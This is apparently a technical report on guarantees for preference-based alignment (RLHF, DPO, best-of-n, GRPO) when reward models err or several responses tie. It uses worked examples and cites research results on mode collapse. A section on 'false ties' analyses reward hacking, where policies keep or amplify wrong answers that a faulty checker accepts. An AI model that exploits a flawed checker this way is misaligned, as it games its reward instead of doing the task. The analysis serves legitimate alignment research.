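# Guarantees for preference-based alignment when the reward model is wrong or several responses are equally good

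## What preference-based alignment optimizes and what its guarantees assume

Preference-based alignment methods train or steer a language model toward the responses people prefer. A model trained only to predict text does not reliably do what a user asks, and for many tasks nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People can usually tell which of two answers they like better, so these methods use those judgements. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, a second model learns from the comparisons to score responses, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

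Theorems now bound how well preference-based alignment can work. Many of them assume that the learned scores are accurate or that each prompt has a single best response, but neither assumption holds in ordinary use.

### From comparisons to a reward

Theorists treat a language model as a *policy* π that assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y to a prompt x. Most of the analysis holds one prompt fixed, so the notation can omit x. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before alignment, which has usually already been trained on example answers.

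Annotators see two responses from π_ref and pick one, rather than scoring each. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) points out that relative judgements take less effort and are less prone to inconsistency, and that ranking N responses yields N(N−1)/2 comparisons, while scoring them yields only N numbers.

Turning choices into numbers requires a model of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It posits that every response has a true reward r*(y), and that

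P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r*(y₁)) / [exp(r*(y₁)) + exp(r*(y₂))] = σ(r*(y₁) − r*(y₂)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards split the votes evenly. A gap of 1 gives the better response 73 percent of the votes, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent.

The reward model r̂ is an estimate of r*, typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number. Fitting it means choosing r̂ to make the observed choices as likely as possible, or equivalently, to minimize the average of −log σ(r̂(y_w) − r̂(y_l)) over the data, where y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l is the one they rejected. This loss depends only on differences between rewards, so a single reward value means nothing by itself, and adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and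 colleagues, 2023) proves that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal policy.

Most of the theory assumes that a numerical reward r* exists, but this assumption is open to question. Chaudhari and colleagues call r* an "oracular" reward, a gold standard that may be neither accessible nor learnable, and they note that a single score per response averages away the differences between annotators. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, go further and doubt that any meaningful numerical reward exists beyond an ordering when the only evidence is comparisons.

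### The KL-regularized objective

Simply searching for the policy with the highest learned reward would send the model toward whatever r̂ happens to overrate. RLHF therefore charges a price for leaving the reference policy, and measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and infinite when π gives weight to a response that π_ref never produces. If the reference splits evenly between two responses, a policy that splits 90–10 sits at a divergence of 0.37 (with natural logarithms). The objective is then to choose π to maximize

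E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where E_π is the average over responses from π, and β, the regularization strength, sets the price of drift. Training has to use r̂ in place of r. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy close to the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it also preserves variety in the output.

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation takes only a few lines. Put both terms under one average, so that the objective becomes the mean under π of r(y) − β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Now define

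π_β(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Z is just the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π_β for the product of π_ref and the exponential turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π‖π_β).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero if π equals π_β and negative otherwise. So π_β, the KL-regularized optimum, is the unique maximizer, even when several responses are equally good. A large β keeps π_β close to the reference policy, while a small β lets the reward dominate.

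Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, note that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ratio π_β(y)/π_ref(y) always lies between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β). The optimal policy can therefore reweight responses the reference policy already produces, but it can't remove one entirely or add a new one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, theorists typically take the optimal policy to be deterministic.

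### Direct preference optimization and best-of-n

Direct preference optimization (DPO) runs the formula for π_β backwards. Taking logarithms gives

r(y) = β log[π_β(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Z is expensive, since it sums over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there the β log Z terms cancel:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log[π_β(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)] − β log[π_β(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)] ).

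Rafailov and colleagues put a trainable policy π_θ in the place of π_β and fit it to the comparisons directly, by minimizing the average of

−log σ( β log[π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ).

DPO removes the separate reward model and the reinforcement-learning loop, but not reward error. Its implicit reward, β log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)], is fitted to the same finite and noisy comparisons and can be wrong in the same ways as a separate reward model. DPO is also less of an outlier than the number of rival methods suggests. In *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, Gaikwad (2025) examines 33 preference objectives, many of them losses on ranked responses, and finds that ten, including DPO, reduce to one algebraic form.

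Best-of-n draws n responses from π_ref, scores each with r̂ and returns the one with the highest score, without training the language model. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the simplest case, two equally likely responses with rewards 0 and 1. The procedure returns the bad response only if all n draws are bad, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. Increasing n raises both the reward and the drift from the reference, much as lowering β does. But best-of-n uses only the order of the learned rewards, so doubling every r̂(y) leaves its output unchanged, while the same doubling changes the KL-regularized optimum exactly as halving β would.

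### What a guarantee bounds

A guarantee is a theorem that puts an upper bound on some quantity under stated conditions. Published guarantees bound different quantities, and a policy can score well on one and poorly on another, so it is worth checking which one a given theorem bounds.

*Regret in true reward* is the expected true reward of some comparison policy minus that of the policy obtained. It contains no penalty for drift. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study this regret for methods that select among sampled responses. They relate it to the reward-model error

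ε² = E_{π_ref}[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²],

the mean squared error on responses from the reference policy, and to the coverage coefficient, which is large when the comparison policy favours responses the reference rarely gives. Sriraman and Block would rather replace expected reward with the *win rate*, the chance of beating a response drawn from the reference, with ties counting one half. Their reason is that comparisons are all anyone observes.

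*KL-regularized regret* is the same kind of gap, but measured on true reward minus the KL penalty, with π_β (computed from r*) as the comparison policy. By the identity above, it equals β KL(π̂‖π_β) for a learned policy π̂, so it measures how far π̂ is from one particular distribution, which by design keeps some probability on poor responses. Wu and colleagues show that total regret over T rounds of feedback grows only like log T, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it cannot in general grow more slowly than √T. However, their online bound for general preferences includes a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

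Under a *recovery* guarantee, a method finds a specific object, such as the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues claim that their parameterization allows exact recovery of that policy. Their claim concerns what the formula can represent, and reaching the policy in practice also takes enough data, successful optimization and preferences that follow Bradley–Terry. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, has the narrower goal of identifying the best response. He measures the true reward lost by always taking the response that the fitted reward ranks first. Under his conditions, getting the expected loss below δ takes a number of comparisons proportional to log(1/δ), against 1/δ for KL-regularized regret.

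An inaccurate reward model can change the optimal policy even when it ranks the responses correctly. Suppose π_ref gives two responses equal probability, their true rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 1. With an accurate reward model, the KL-regularized optimum picks the good response 73 percent of the time. If the reward model instead gives the good response a score of 2, the resulting policy picks it 88 percent of the time.

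| Quantity | Accurate reward (1, 0) | Exaggerated reward (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Regret in true reward, against always giving the good response | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| KL-regularized regret | 0 | 0.07 |
| Response ranked first | the good one | the good one |

The reward model's error made the policy better by one measure and worse by another, and did not change which response ranked first. None of these three measures is correct in general. KL-regularized regret is useful to someone who will deploy the randomized policy and values closeness to the reference for its own sake, but it is of little use to someone who will use the reward model to select a single output.

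### Why ordinary prompts break the assumptions

The theorems differ in how strongly they assume a unique best response. Beirami and colleagues assume that no two responses have the same reward, which they describe as "fairly non-restrictive" and adopt for clarity. Kang makes a stronger assumption, that every reward function the learner might fit has one best response whose reward exceeds that of every other response by at least a fixed margin.

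Real prompts often have several good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 37,426 short English queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and used GPT-4o to sort them by whether they allow one valid response or several. It classed 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed-ended. The queries were filtered, some ambiguous ones were reworded, and the labels were machine-made, so the three-to-one ratio may not hold for chatbot prompts in general. It still suggests that prompts with several good answers are not a special case. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the earlier paper's main finding, that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions, but the counts of prompt types do not depend on that finding.

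Even a closed-ended prompt with one correct answer has many correct responses, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes such near-copies as especially natural in language-model settings, and warns that the learned reward can depend on how the sampled candidates happen to represent the same substantive answer.

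For some theorems, excluding ties rules out almost nothing, because two real-valued rewards are almost never exactly equal. This reasoning fails when the reward is binary, as it is for a mathematics answer that is either right or wrong, because all correct responses then tie. It also does little for results that need a margin. Kang justifies his margin as a difference large enough to matter to users, and two phrasings of one answer do not differ by that much.

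Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgements on each of 500 response pairs and found that annotators often disagreed about which response was better. Disagreement does not necessarily mean that annotators are indifferent, since half may strongly prefer one response and half the other. The Bradley–Terry model cannot distinguish this from indifference, because it assigns two responses equal reward whenever the votes split evenly.

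Accuracy fails for a more basic reason, which is that there are far more possible responses than feedback data can cover. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that make up a model's text), there are more than 10⁴⁵⁰ strings of 100 tokens, while feedback datasets contain thousands to millions of items. Chaudhari and colleagues observe that many reward functions fit such data perfectly and that almost all of them are wrong elsewhere. Theorists often deal with this by assuming *realizability*, which means that the true reward or preference model is among the candidates the learner searches, so the learner can find it with enough data. Huang and colleagues instead take r̂ as given and include its error ε² in the bound.

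More data on other prompts does not necessarily help. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a worst-case problem in which any yes-or-no reward learned from training prompts is wrong at least half the time, on average, on a prompt outside the training set. The paper leaves open whether a similar result holds for real-valued rewards.

Ties and errors also compound each other. Jiang and colleagues report that reward models give diverging scores to responses that people rate about equally, and that model scores correlate less with human ratings on such responses. Part of that drop is expected, because any correlation shrinks when the human ratings barely vary. The diverging scores are the bigger worry, because an optimizer will favour whichever of two equally good responses scores higher.

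### A four-response example

One prompt with four possible responses can show both failures. The prompt is "Name a prime number between 20 and 30". Responses A ("23") and B ("29") are both correct. Response C ("27") is a common mistake, and response D ("25") comes with a fluent but false proof.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward r* | Learned reward r̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
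| B | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.01 | 0 | 2 |

The optimal set (all responses that share the highest true reward) is {A, B}, and the margin between that set and the next best response is 1. The reference policy gives A five times the probability of B, although neither is better. Its expected true reward is 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.60.

The reward model scores A, B and C correctly but gives D a reward of 2 when its true reward is 0, which ranks D above everything else. The standard measure of its error is still small. The squared error on D is (2 − 0)² = 4, but D appears only once in a hundred responses, so ε² = 0.01 × 4 = 0.04. The average learned reward under the reference policy is 0.62, close to the true average of 0.60.

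Such an error is easy to produce. If annotators compare pairs drawn from the reference policy, about 2 percent of the pairs contain D, and a set of 50 comparisons has a 37 percent chance of containing no D, in which case r̂(D) is pure extrapolation. Suppose instead that D appears exactly once, against one of the other three responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it wins that comparison 36 percent of the time, partly because it ties with C and partly because annotators sometimes pick the worse response. If D wins, a fit with no limit on the size of the rewards would increase r̂(D) indefinitely, because the data contain no comparison that D loses.

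## How KL-regularized RLHF divides probability among equally good responses

Responses A and B in the example are both correct, so expected reward does not depend on how often the aligned model gives one rather than the other. Under the KL-regularized objective, the reference policy settles the split. Dividing the formula for π_β at one response by the formula at another cancels Z and leaves

π_β(y₁)/π_β(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

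If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, and the ratio of the responses' probabilities is the same as under the reference policy at every β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this objective never raises the probability of a rare correct answer relative to a common one with the same reward, even if β is lowered.

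With the true rewards, the optimum for the four-response example looks like this:

| β | A | B | C | D | A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 10% | 39% | 1% | 5 to 1 |
| 1 | 66.9% | 13.4% | 19.2% | 0.5% | 5 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 76.4% | 15.3% | 8.1% | 0.2% | 5 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 83.3% | 16.7% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 5 to 1 |

Lowering β moves probability from C and D to the correct answers, A and B, but A is always five times as probable as B. The ratio is also 5 to 1 under the learned reward, which scores A and B equally, although D then has nearly all the probability at β = 0.1. If a DPO policy's implicit rewards for two responses are equal, their probabilities also keep the reference ratio, because DPO uses the same formula.

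The result extends to groups of responses. If every phrasing of "23" and every phrasing of "29" earns the same reward, the total probabilities of the two answers stay in the same ratio as under the reference policy, however many phrasings each answer has.

Replacing the KL penalty with another divergence doesn't change how probability is divided among equally good responses. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), the optimal policy is βπ_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)) for some constant Λ, so responses with equal rewards again keep their probability ratio under π_ref. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion for the wider family of f-divergences, which average a convex function of π(y)/π_ref(y).

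Xiao and colleagues regard this inheritance as a bias that persists even with a perfect reward model. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer B to A. At β = 1, the aligned policy multiplies those odds (1.5 to 1 for B) by the reference odds (1 to 5), so when it gives one of the two responses, it gives B only 23 percent of the time. If the reference policy is skewed enough, the minority response almost never appears, which they call *preference collapse*.

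A ratio of 5 to 1 is mild for a real model. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, the reference policy usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that response length is the cause, since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Thirty extra tokens with a probability of 0.8 each make a response about 800 times less likely, regardless of its quality.

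### The limit of weak regularization

Expected reward alone has infinitely many maximizers in the example: always A, always B, and every mixture of the two. With the KL penalty there is exactly one, however small β is. To see where it goes as β shrinks, let r_max be the highest reward and rewrite the optimum as

π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(−(r_max − r(y))/β).

For a response in the optimal set, the exponent is zero at every β. For any other response, it tends to minus infinity as β approaches 0. The limit is therefore the reference policy restricted to the optimal set and renormalized, so A has probability 0.50/0.60 ≈ 0.83 and B has 0.10/0.60 ≈ 0.17. If the optimal set has reference probability P and margin m, the total probability of all other responses is at most ((1 − P)/P) exp(−m/β), which is about 0.00003 in the example at β = 0.1.

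Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this limit the *filtered model*, here written π_*, and shows that it is the closest to the reference among all policies that always give a best response. For any such policy q,

KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖π_*) − log P,

which is smallest when q = π_*. In the example, the 5-to-1 split has a divergence of 0.51 from the reference, always giving A has 0.69, and an even split has 0.80. By this measure, dividing the probability equally is a bigger departure from the reference than never giving B at all.

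So β controls how often the policy is right, and has no say in which right answer it gives. For rewards of 0 and 1, Dymetman derives the strength needed to reach a given accuracy μ:

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − P)/P).

Reaching 90 percent accuracy in the example requires β ≈ 0.56. If the reference policy were correct only 10 percent of the time, the same accuracy would require β ≈ 0.23, so a fixed β produces different accuracy depending on the reference policy.

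Papers disagree about whether this objective causes *mode collapse*, the concentration of output on a few responses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that KL regularization prevents it, on the grounds that the optimum gives every response nonzero probability. GX-Chen and colleagues say the objective produces collapse by design. Both start from the same formula but define collapse differently. GX-Chen and colleagues want every high-reward response to have high probability, while the proof requires only nonzero probability. A response with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ meets that requirement, although no user will ever see it.

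### Small reward errors inside a tie

Responses that tie under r* may not tie under r̂, and a small β magnifies the difference. Suppose the reward model scores A at 1.1 and B at 0.9. At β = 0.1, this error multiplies the reference policy's 5 to 1 ratio by exp(0.2/0.1) ≈ 7.4, giving about 37 to 1, and B's share falls from 17 percent to under 3. The same error gives about 6 to 1 at β = 1 and more than two billion to one at β = 0.01. If the error had favoured B by the same amount, B would have become the more common answer at β = 0.1, by about 3 to 2.

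GX-Chen and colleagues calculate that a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.001, a setting they describe as commonly used, multiplies the ratio by more than 10⁴³. They also derive the gap that makes two responses equally likely. In the example, B's learned reward must exceed A's by β log 5, which is 1.61 at β = 1, 0.16 at β = 0.1 and 0.016 at β = 0.01. At small β, ordinary reward-model noise can be much larger than this gap, and the noise then determines which correct answer the model gives.

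The usual measures of quality barely reflect this. Scoring A at 1.1 and B at 0.9 adds 0.006 to the reward-model error ε², compared with 0.04 from the single mistake on D. The regret in true reward is essentially zero because both answers are right, and the KL-regularized regret is only about 0.01 at β = 0.1. A theorem could therefore guarantee that all three quantities are small even though B nearly disappears. Given the diverging scores that Jiang and colleagues found, it makes sense to test how much a reward model's scores vary among equally good answers, as well as how accurately it separates good answers from bad ones.

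### False ties

An inaccurate reward can also create a tie where none exists. This happens easily in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each response and returns 1 or 0. Suppose the program for the prime-number prompt accepts any odd number between 20 and 30 that does not end in 5. It returns 1 for A and B, but also for C ("27"), which is not prime.

The ratio formula then preserves C's probability relative to A's, just as it does B's. As β goes to 0, A gets 50.5 percent, B gets 10.1 percent and C gets 39.4 percent. The measured reward reaches its maximum of 1, while the true accuracy rises only from 60 percent to 60.6 percent. No value of β lowers C's probability relative to A's, because the penalty depends on the reference probabilities and the reference policy gives "27" a fairly high probability.

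*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) defines the hack fraction as the share of accepted responses that are wrong. At the KL-regularized optimum, this fraction equals its value under the reference policy on every prompt and at every β. On this account, training cannot change the share of accepted responses that exploit a faulty checker.

Li and colleagues measured how actual training departs from that prediction. They trained a small transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with only 100 possible answers so that they could compute every probability exactly. The checker accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer per problem. They held that error rate fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. The hack fraction started at about 0.13. It fell to 0.025 when each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem, and averaged 0.16 when the same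 wrong answer was accepted for all 64.

This happens because a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Training on problems where "27" is an accepted answer makes "27" more likely on other problems, and training on problems where it isn't makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own parameters, the dependence on sharing disappeared.

At the main learning rate, the evidence that training suppresses isolated errors is stronger than the evidence that it amplifies shared ones. The ten runs behind the 0.16 average ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, with a median below the starting value. At three times that learning rate, all ten runs amplified the shared error, by 0.6 on average. The direction of the drift therefore depends on the optimizer settings as well as the checker, but the formula for π_β includes neither the learning rate nor the other prompts.

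### When the KL term is absent or too weak

The KL penalty makes one split optimal, but that split's advantage over others shrinks to zero as β does. A policy that always answers A scores about 0.18β below the optimum. At β = 0.001, the gap is about 0.0002 in an objective whose value is close to 1. Some practitioners drop the penalty altogether, which makes the gap exactly zero.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, argue that training does not leave the split where it found it in this situation. They study Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm that samples a group of K responses and reinforces those that score above the group average. All correct responses in a group get the same positive weight, A⁺, called the advantage. Lochab and colleagues describe a cycle in four steps:

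1. Common answers turn up more often. A response with probability π(y) appears Kπ(y) times on average. In a group of eight, the example's A appears four times and B 0.8 times, and 43 percent of groups contain no B.
2. Each appearance contributes its own update, so the expected push toward a correct response is proportional to its current probability.
3. The gap widens. The log-ratio of two correct responses grows on average by ηA⁺K(π(y₁) − π(y₂)) per step, where η is the learning rate, and a wider gap makes the next step larger.
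4. Rare answers drop out of the samples. Once B falls to 1 percent, it appears in only 8 percent of groups. In the others it gets no reinforcement and loses probability whenever A gains some.

To check the mechanism, Lochab and colleagues built a toy policy over a short list of outputs, three of them correct, and tracked every output's probability during training. All four steps appeared, and the probability ended up on the correct output that had been most probable at the start. When the outputs started with equal probabilities, random imbalances in the samples were enough to make training collapse onto a single arbitrary output.

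Sampling noise is not essential. Under exact gradient ascent on a 0/1 reward, Li and colleagues give the rate of change of log(π(y₁)/π(y₂)) for two accepted responses on one prompt as proportional to

(π(y₁) − π(y₂))(1 − V),

where V is the probability of an accepted response. The leader still pulls away, but the factor 1 − V slows the drift as the policy improves. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive an equivalent equation and describe the result as exponential and unavoidable, whatever the regularization. That overstates it. Exponential growth requires the advantage to stay fixed, and with tied 0/1 rewards it shrinks toward zero as accuracy rises. A KL term also adds a restoring force to the equation, so that the optimum has the reference ratio rather than a single winner.

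Real training may not reach that optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either "1" or "2", with equal reward for each and a KL penalty. Across several values of β, all but one run collapsed to a single answer. Most runs settled on "1", the more likely answer under the base model. The other collapsed runs settled on "2". The sampling feedback can explain those runs, but the objective can't, because the KL-regularized optimum never prefers the less likely of two answers with equal reward.

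Dymetman offers a further reason for collapse at small β. A language model may be unable to represent the filtered model, which requires balancing probability across every correct answer, but can easily memorize one correct answer. He tested this on sequences of three symbols, counting a sequence as correct if it began and ended with the same symbol. In his policy, each symbol depended only on the one before it, so the policy could not represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2 it put 97 percent of its probability on three of the nine correct sequences, and at β = 0.1 it put 97 percent on just one. A different policy in the same restricted class came almost twice as close to the filtered model. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction with an illustration, not as a theorem about language models.

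### Repairs that change the target

If the reference ratio is unwanted, the direct remedy is to optimize for a different distribution. The proposals disagree about which one. Applied to the example with the true rewards, they aim at the following:

| Target | A | B | C | D | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-regularized optimum, β = 1 | 66.9% | 13.4% | 19.2% | 0.5% | 0.80 |
| Preference matching | 36.6% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 0.73 |
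| Conditional preference matching, α = 0.05 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% | 0.2% | 0.84 |
| Mode anchoring, β = 0.1 | 50% | 50% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 1.00 |
| Inverse probability scaling | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| Uniform-correct policy | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

**Preference matching.** Xiao and colleagues want the policy's probabilities to reproduce the preferences in the reward model, so that π(y) ∝ exp(r(y)). They ask which regularizer R(π(y)), added to the reward, has this distribution as its optimum. The conditions for an optimum yield a differential equation,

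πR″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0,

whose solutions are R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π. The constants do not affect the optimum, so the objective amounts to maximizing E_π[r(y) − log π(y)], which is expected reward plus the entropy of the policy. The reference policy has disappeared from the formula. A and B now get equal shares, but D also rises from 1 percent to 13.

Most strings a real model can produce are gibberish, and only the reference policy keeps their probability low. Training OPT-1.3B on this objective raised its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable its text is, from about 7 to over 2,300. Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version, which applies −log π(y) to responses whose reference probability is at least α and the ordinary KL penalty, −log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), to the rest.

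They report that the conditional version improves alignment with human preferences by 29 percent on Llama-2-7B and 41 percent on OPT-1.3B, measured by what they call preference matching divergence. For each test prompt, they generate two responses and compute the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for them and the reward model's Bradley–Terry preference. The average fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, which still leaves a large mismatch. No human judged the outputs for this measure, so the improvement is in agreement with the reward model.

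In the same Llama-2-7B comparison, perplexity also rose from 4.82 to 5.64 and average length from 108 to 254. The reported entropy, which Xiao and colleagues use to measure diversity, fell from 1.05 to 0.79, so a better match on pairs evidently doesn't guarantee more varied text.

**Mode anchoring.** GX-Chen and colleagues keep the KL penalty and alter the reward to cancel the reference ratio. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good response and chooses as its anchor z the good response with the highest reference probability. Every response above the threshold then receives the reward

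r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)),

and responses below it keep their original reward. In the example, A is the anchor and B gets exactly the β log 5 bonus that equal shares require.

On the task with answers "1" and "2", the model learned to produce both nearly equally often in many MARA runs. GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on chatbot prompts with a learned reward. The number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.14 or 4.62 with MARA, depending on the form of KL penalty, compared with 3.96 with GRPO and 4.01 for the untrained model. Scores from a second reward model, not used in training, also improved. But MARA's diversity of meaning, measured with text embeddings, was no better than GRPO's and lower than the untrained model's. In a drug-design task, MARA found more high-scoring molecules on average, but it did not consistently find more structurally distinct families of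 molecules.

**Inverse probability scaling.** Common outcomes gain probability because they appear in more samples. Sinha and colleagues counter this feedback loop by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, r(y)/π(y). The gradient must treat the denominator as a constant, because otherwise the probabilities would cancel and leave nothing to optimize. The learning dynamics then have a fixed point at π(y) ∝ r(y). Their algorithm, IPS-GRPO, estimates π(y) from how often the outcome appears in the sampled group.

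Sinha and colleagues tested IPS-GRPO on a grid with several equally rewarding regions. In two dimensions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while IPS-GRPO covered them all and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the reduction was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

A target proportional to reward makes sense for a checker that returns 0 or 1, but it fits preference data badly because comparisons do not determine the reward's zero point. Adding 5 to every reward in the example changes the proportional target from an even split between A and B to nearly equal shares for all four responses.

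**Uniform-correct training.** Lochab and colleagues add an explicit penalty for uneven treatment of correct answers. Let Z₊ be the total probability of correct responses, q the policy restricted to them, and u the uniform distribution over them. Their method, UCPO, maximizes

log Z₊ − τ KL(u‖q).

For any τ > 0, the unique optimum assigns equal probability to all correct responses and zero to incorrect ones. During training, the method shifts part of GRPO's update from common correct responses to rarer correct ones.

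Lochab and colleagues support this target by proving that the uniform policy retains the most probability in the worst case if a change in conditions disables a limited number of correct responses. They also state that it is the exact optimum of expected reward plus a small enough entropy bonus, but it is only the limit as the bonus shrinks to zero. At any positive bonus strength, the formula for π_β with a uniform reference gives every wrong response some probability.

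The experiments cover three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five sets of competition mathematics problems, without a KL penalty. Pass@64, the share of problems on which at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, shows the gain:

| Model | Pass@64, GRPO | Pass@64, UCPO | Pass@1, GRPO | Pass@1, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 74.8% | 78.3% | 41.8% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.7% | 83.3% | 47.4% | 47.6% |
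| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.4% | 73.2% | 34.1% | 33.9% |

Accuracy on a single attempt held steady on the two larger models and fell by two points on the smallest. Lochab and colleagues also measured the share of equations in each correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem, which rose from 0.182 to 0.215. Of the methods described here, this one has the most direct evidence that the extra variety is useful, because the models solved more of the problems.

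### Whether an uneven split is a fault

Maximizing expected reward does not require variety. If someone asks once for a prime between 20 and 30, "23" and "29" are equally good answers, and a policy that always answers "23" has zero regret in true reward. If variety has value, the reward should include it. When the reward omits variety, a lack of it in the responses does not mean the optimizer has malfunctioned.

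The KL penalty is only one cause of concentration. According to the conference abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, the target distribution depends jointly on the reward, the reference policy, and the type and strength of the regularizer. If the reference policy gives the responses equal probability and their rewards are equal, the same objective splits probability evenly among them. In the four-response example, B keeps 17 percent of the probability even in the limit, so the distribution does not collapse onto a single response.

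This reply works for a user who wants one answer. It is much weaker if the model makes 64 attempts at a hard problem, since attempts that all use the same approach fail together. It is also weak when the frequencies themselves carry information. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that consults a model about its menu and needs to know whether customers' preferences split 90 to 10 or 20 to 80.

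An equal split is not obviously right, because it depends on what counts as a separate response. If a model has two ways to write "29" and one way to write "23", a uniform distribution over correct strings gives "29" two thirds of the probability only because it has an extra wording. The KL-regularized optimum avoids this problem because different wordings of an answer share the probability the reference policy gave the answer as a whole. Lochab and colleagues define a "response" in their theory as a cluster of solutions with the same strategy, but their training formula weights individual responses by their own probabilities.

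Equal shares also remove a protection against errors in the reward. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts D's false proof along with A and B. The KL-regularized objective gives D at most 1.6 percent of the probability, because the reference policy rarely produces it, while a uniform target gives it a third.

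## What ranking losses and DPO learn when responses tie

An aligned policy can give equally good responses very different probabilities even when it optimizes the correct reward. DPO and related ranking losses make these probabilities harder to control because they use labels for which response won rather than rewards. Most preference datasets have no label for a tie, so any tied pair left in the data is still assigned a winner. Developers often remove near-ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites two examples: the Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar quality before running DPO, and the Qwen2 team kept only the responses its reward model scored highest and lowest.

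### One tied pair under different losses

Take A ("23") and B ("29"), which are both correct and have reference probabilities of 50 and 10 percent. Let d be the difference between their implicit rewards:

d = β log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − β log[π(B)/π_ref(B)].

Papers on DPO call d the reward margin. "Implicit gap" is a safer name here, since the margin in this report is a gap in true reward. If a share α of annotators picks A, the average DPO loss on the pair is

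−α log σ(d) − (1 − α) log σ(−d).

Its derivative is σ(d) − α, so the loss is lowest at d = log(α/(1 − α)). In terms of probabilities,

π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × (α/(1 − α))^(1/β).

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves this formula for both perfectly optimized DPO and perfectly optimized RLHF. When annotators split evenly, the last factor is 1, so A stays five times as probable as B. At β = 0.1, DPO makes the two equally probable only if 54 percent of annotators prefer B.

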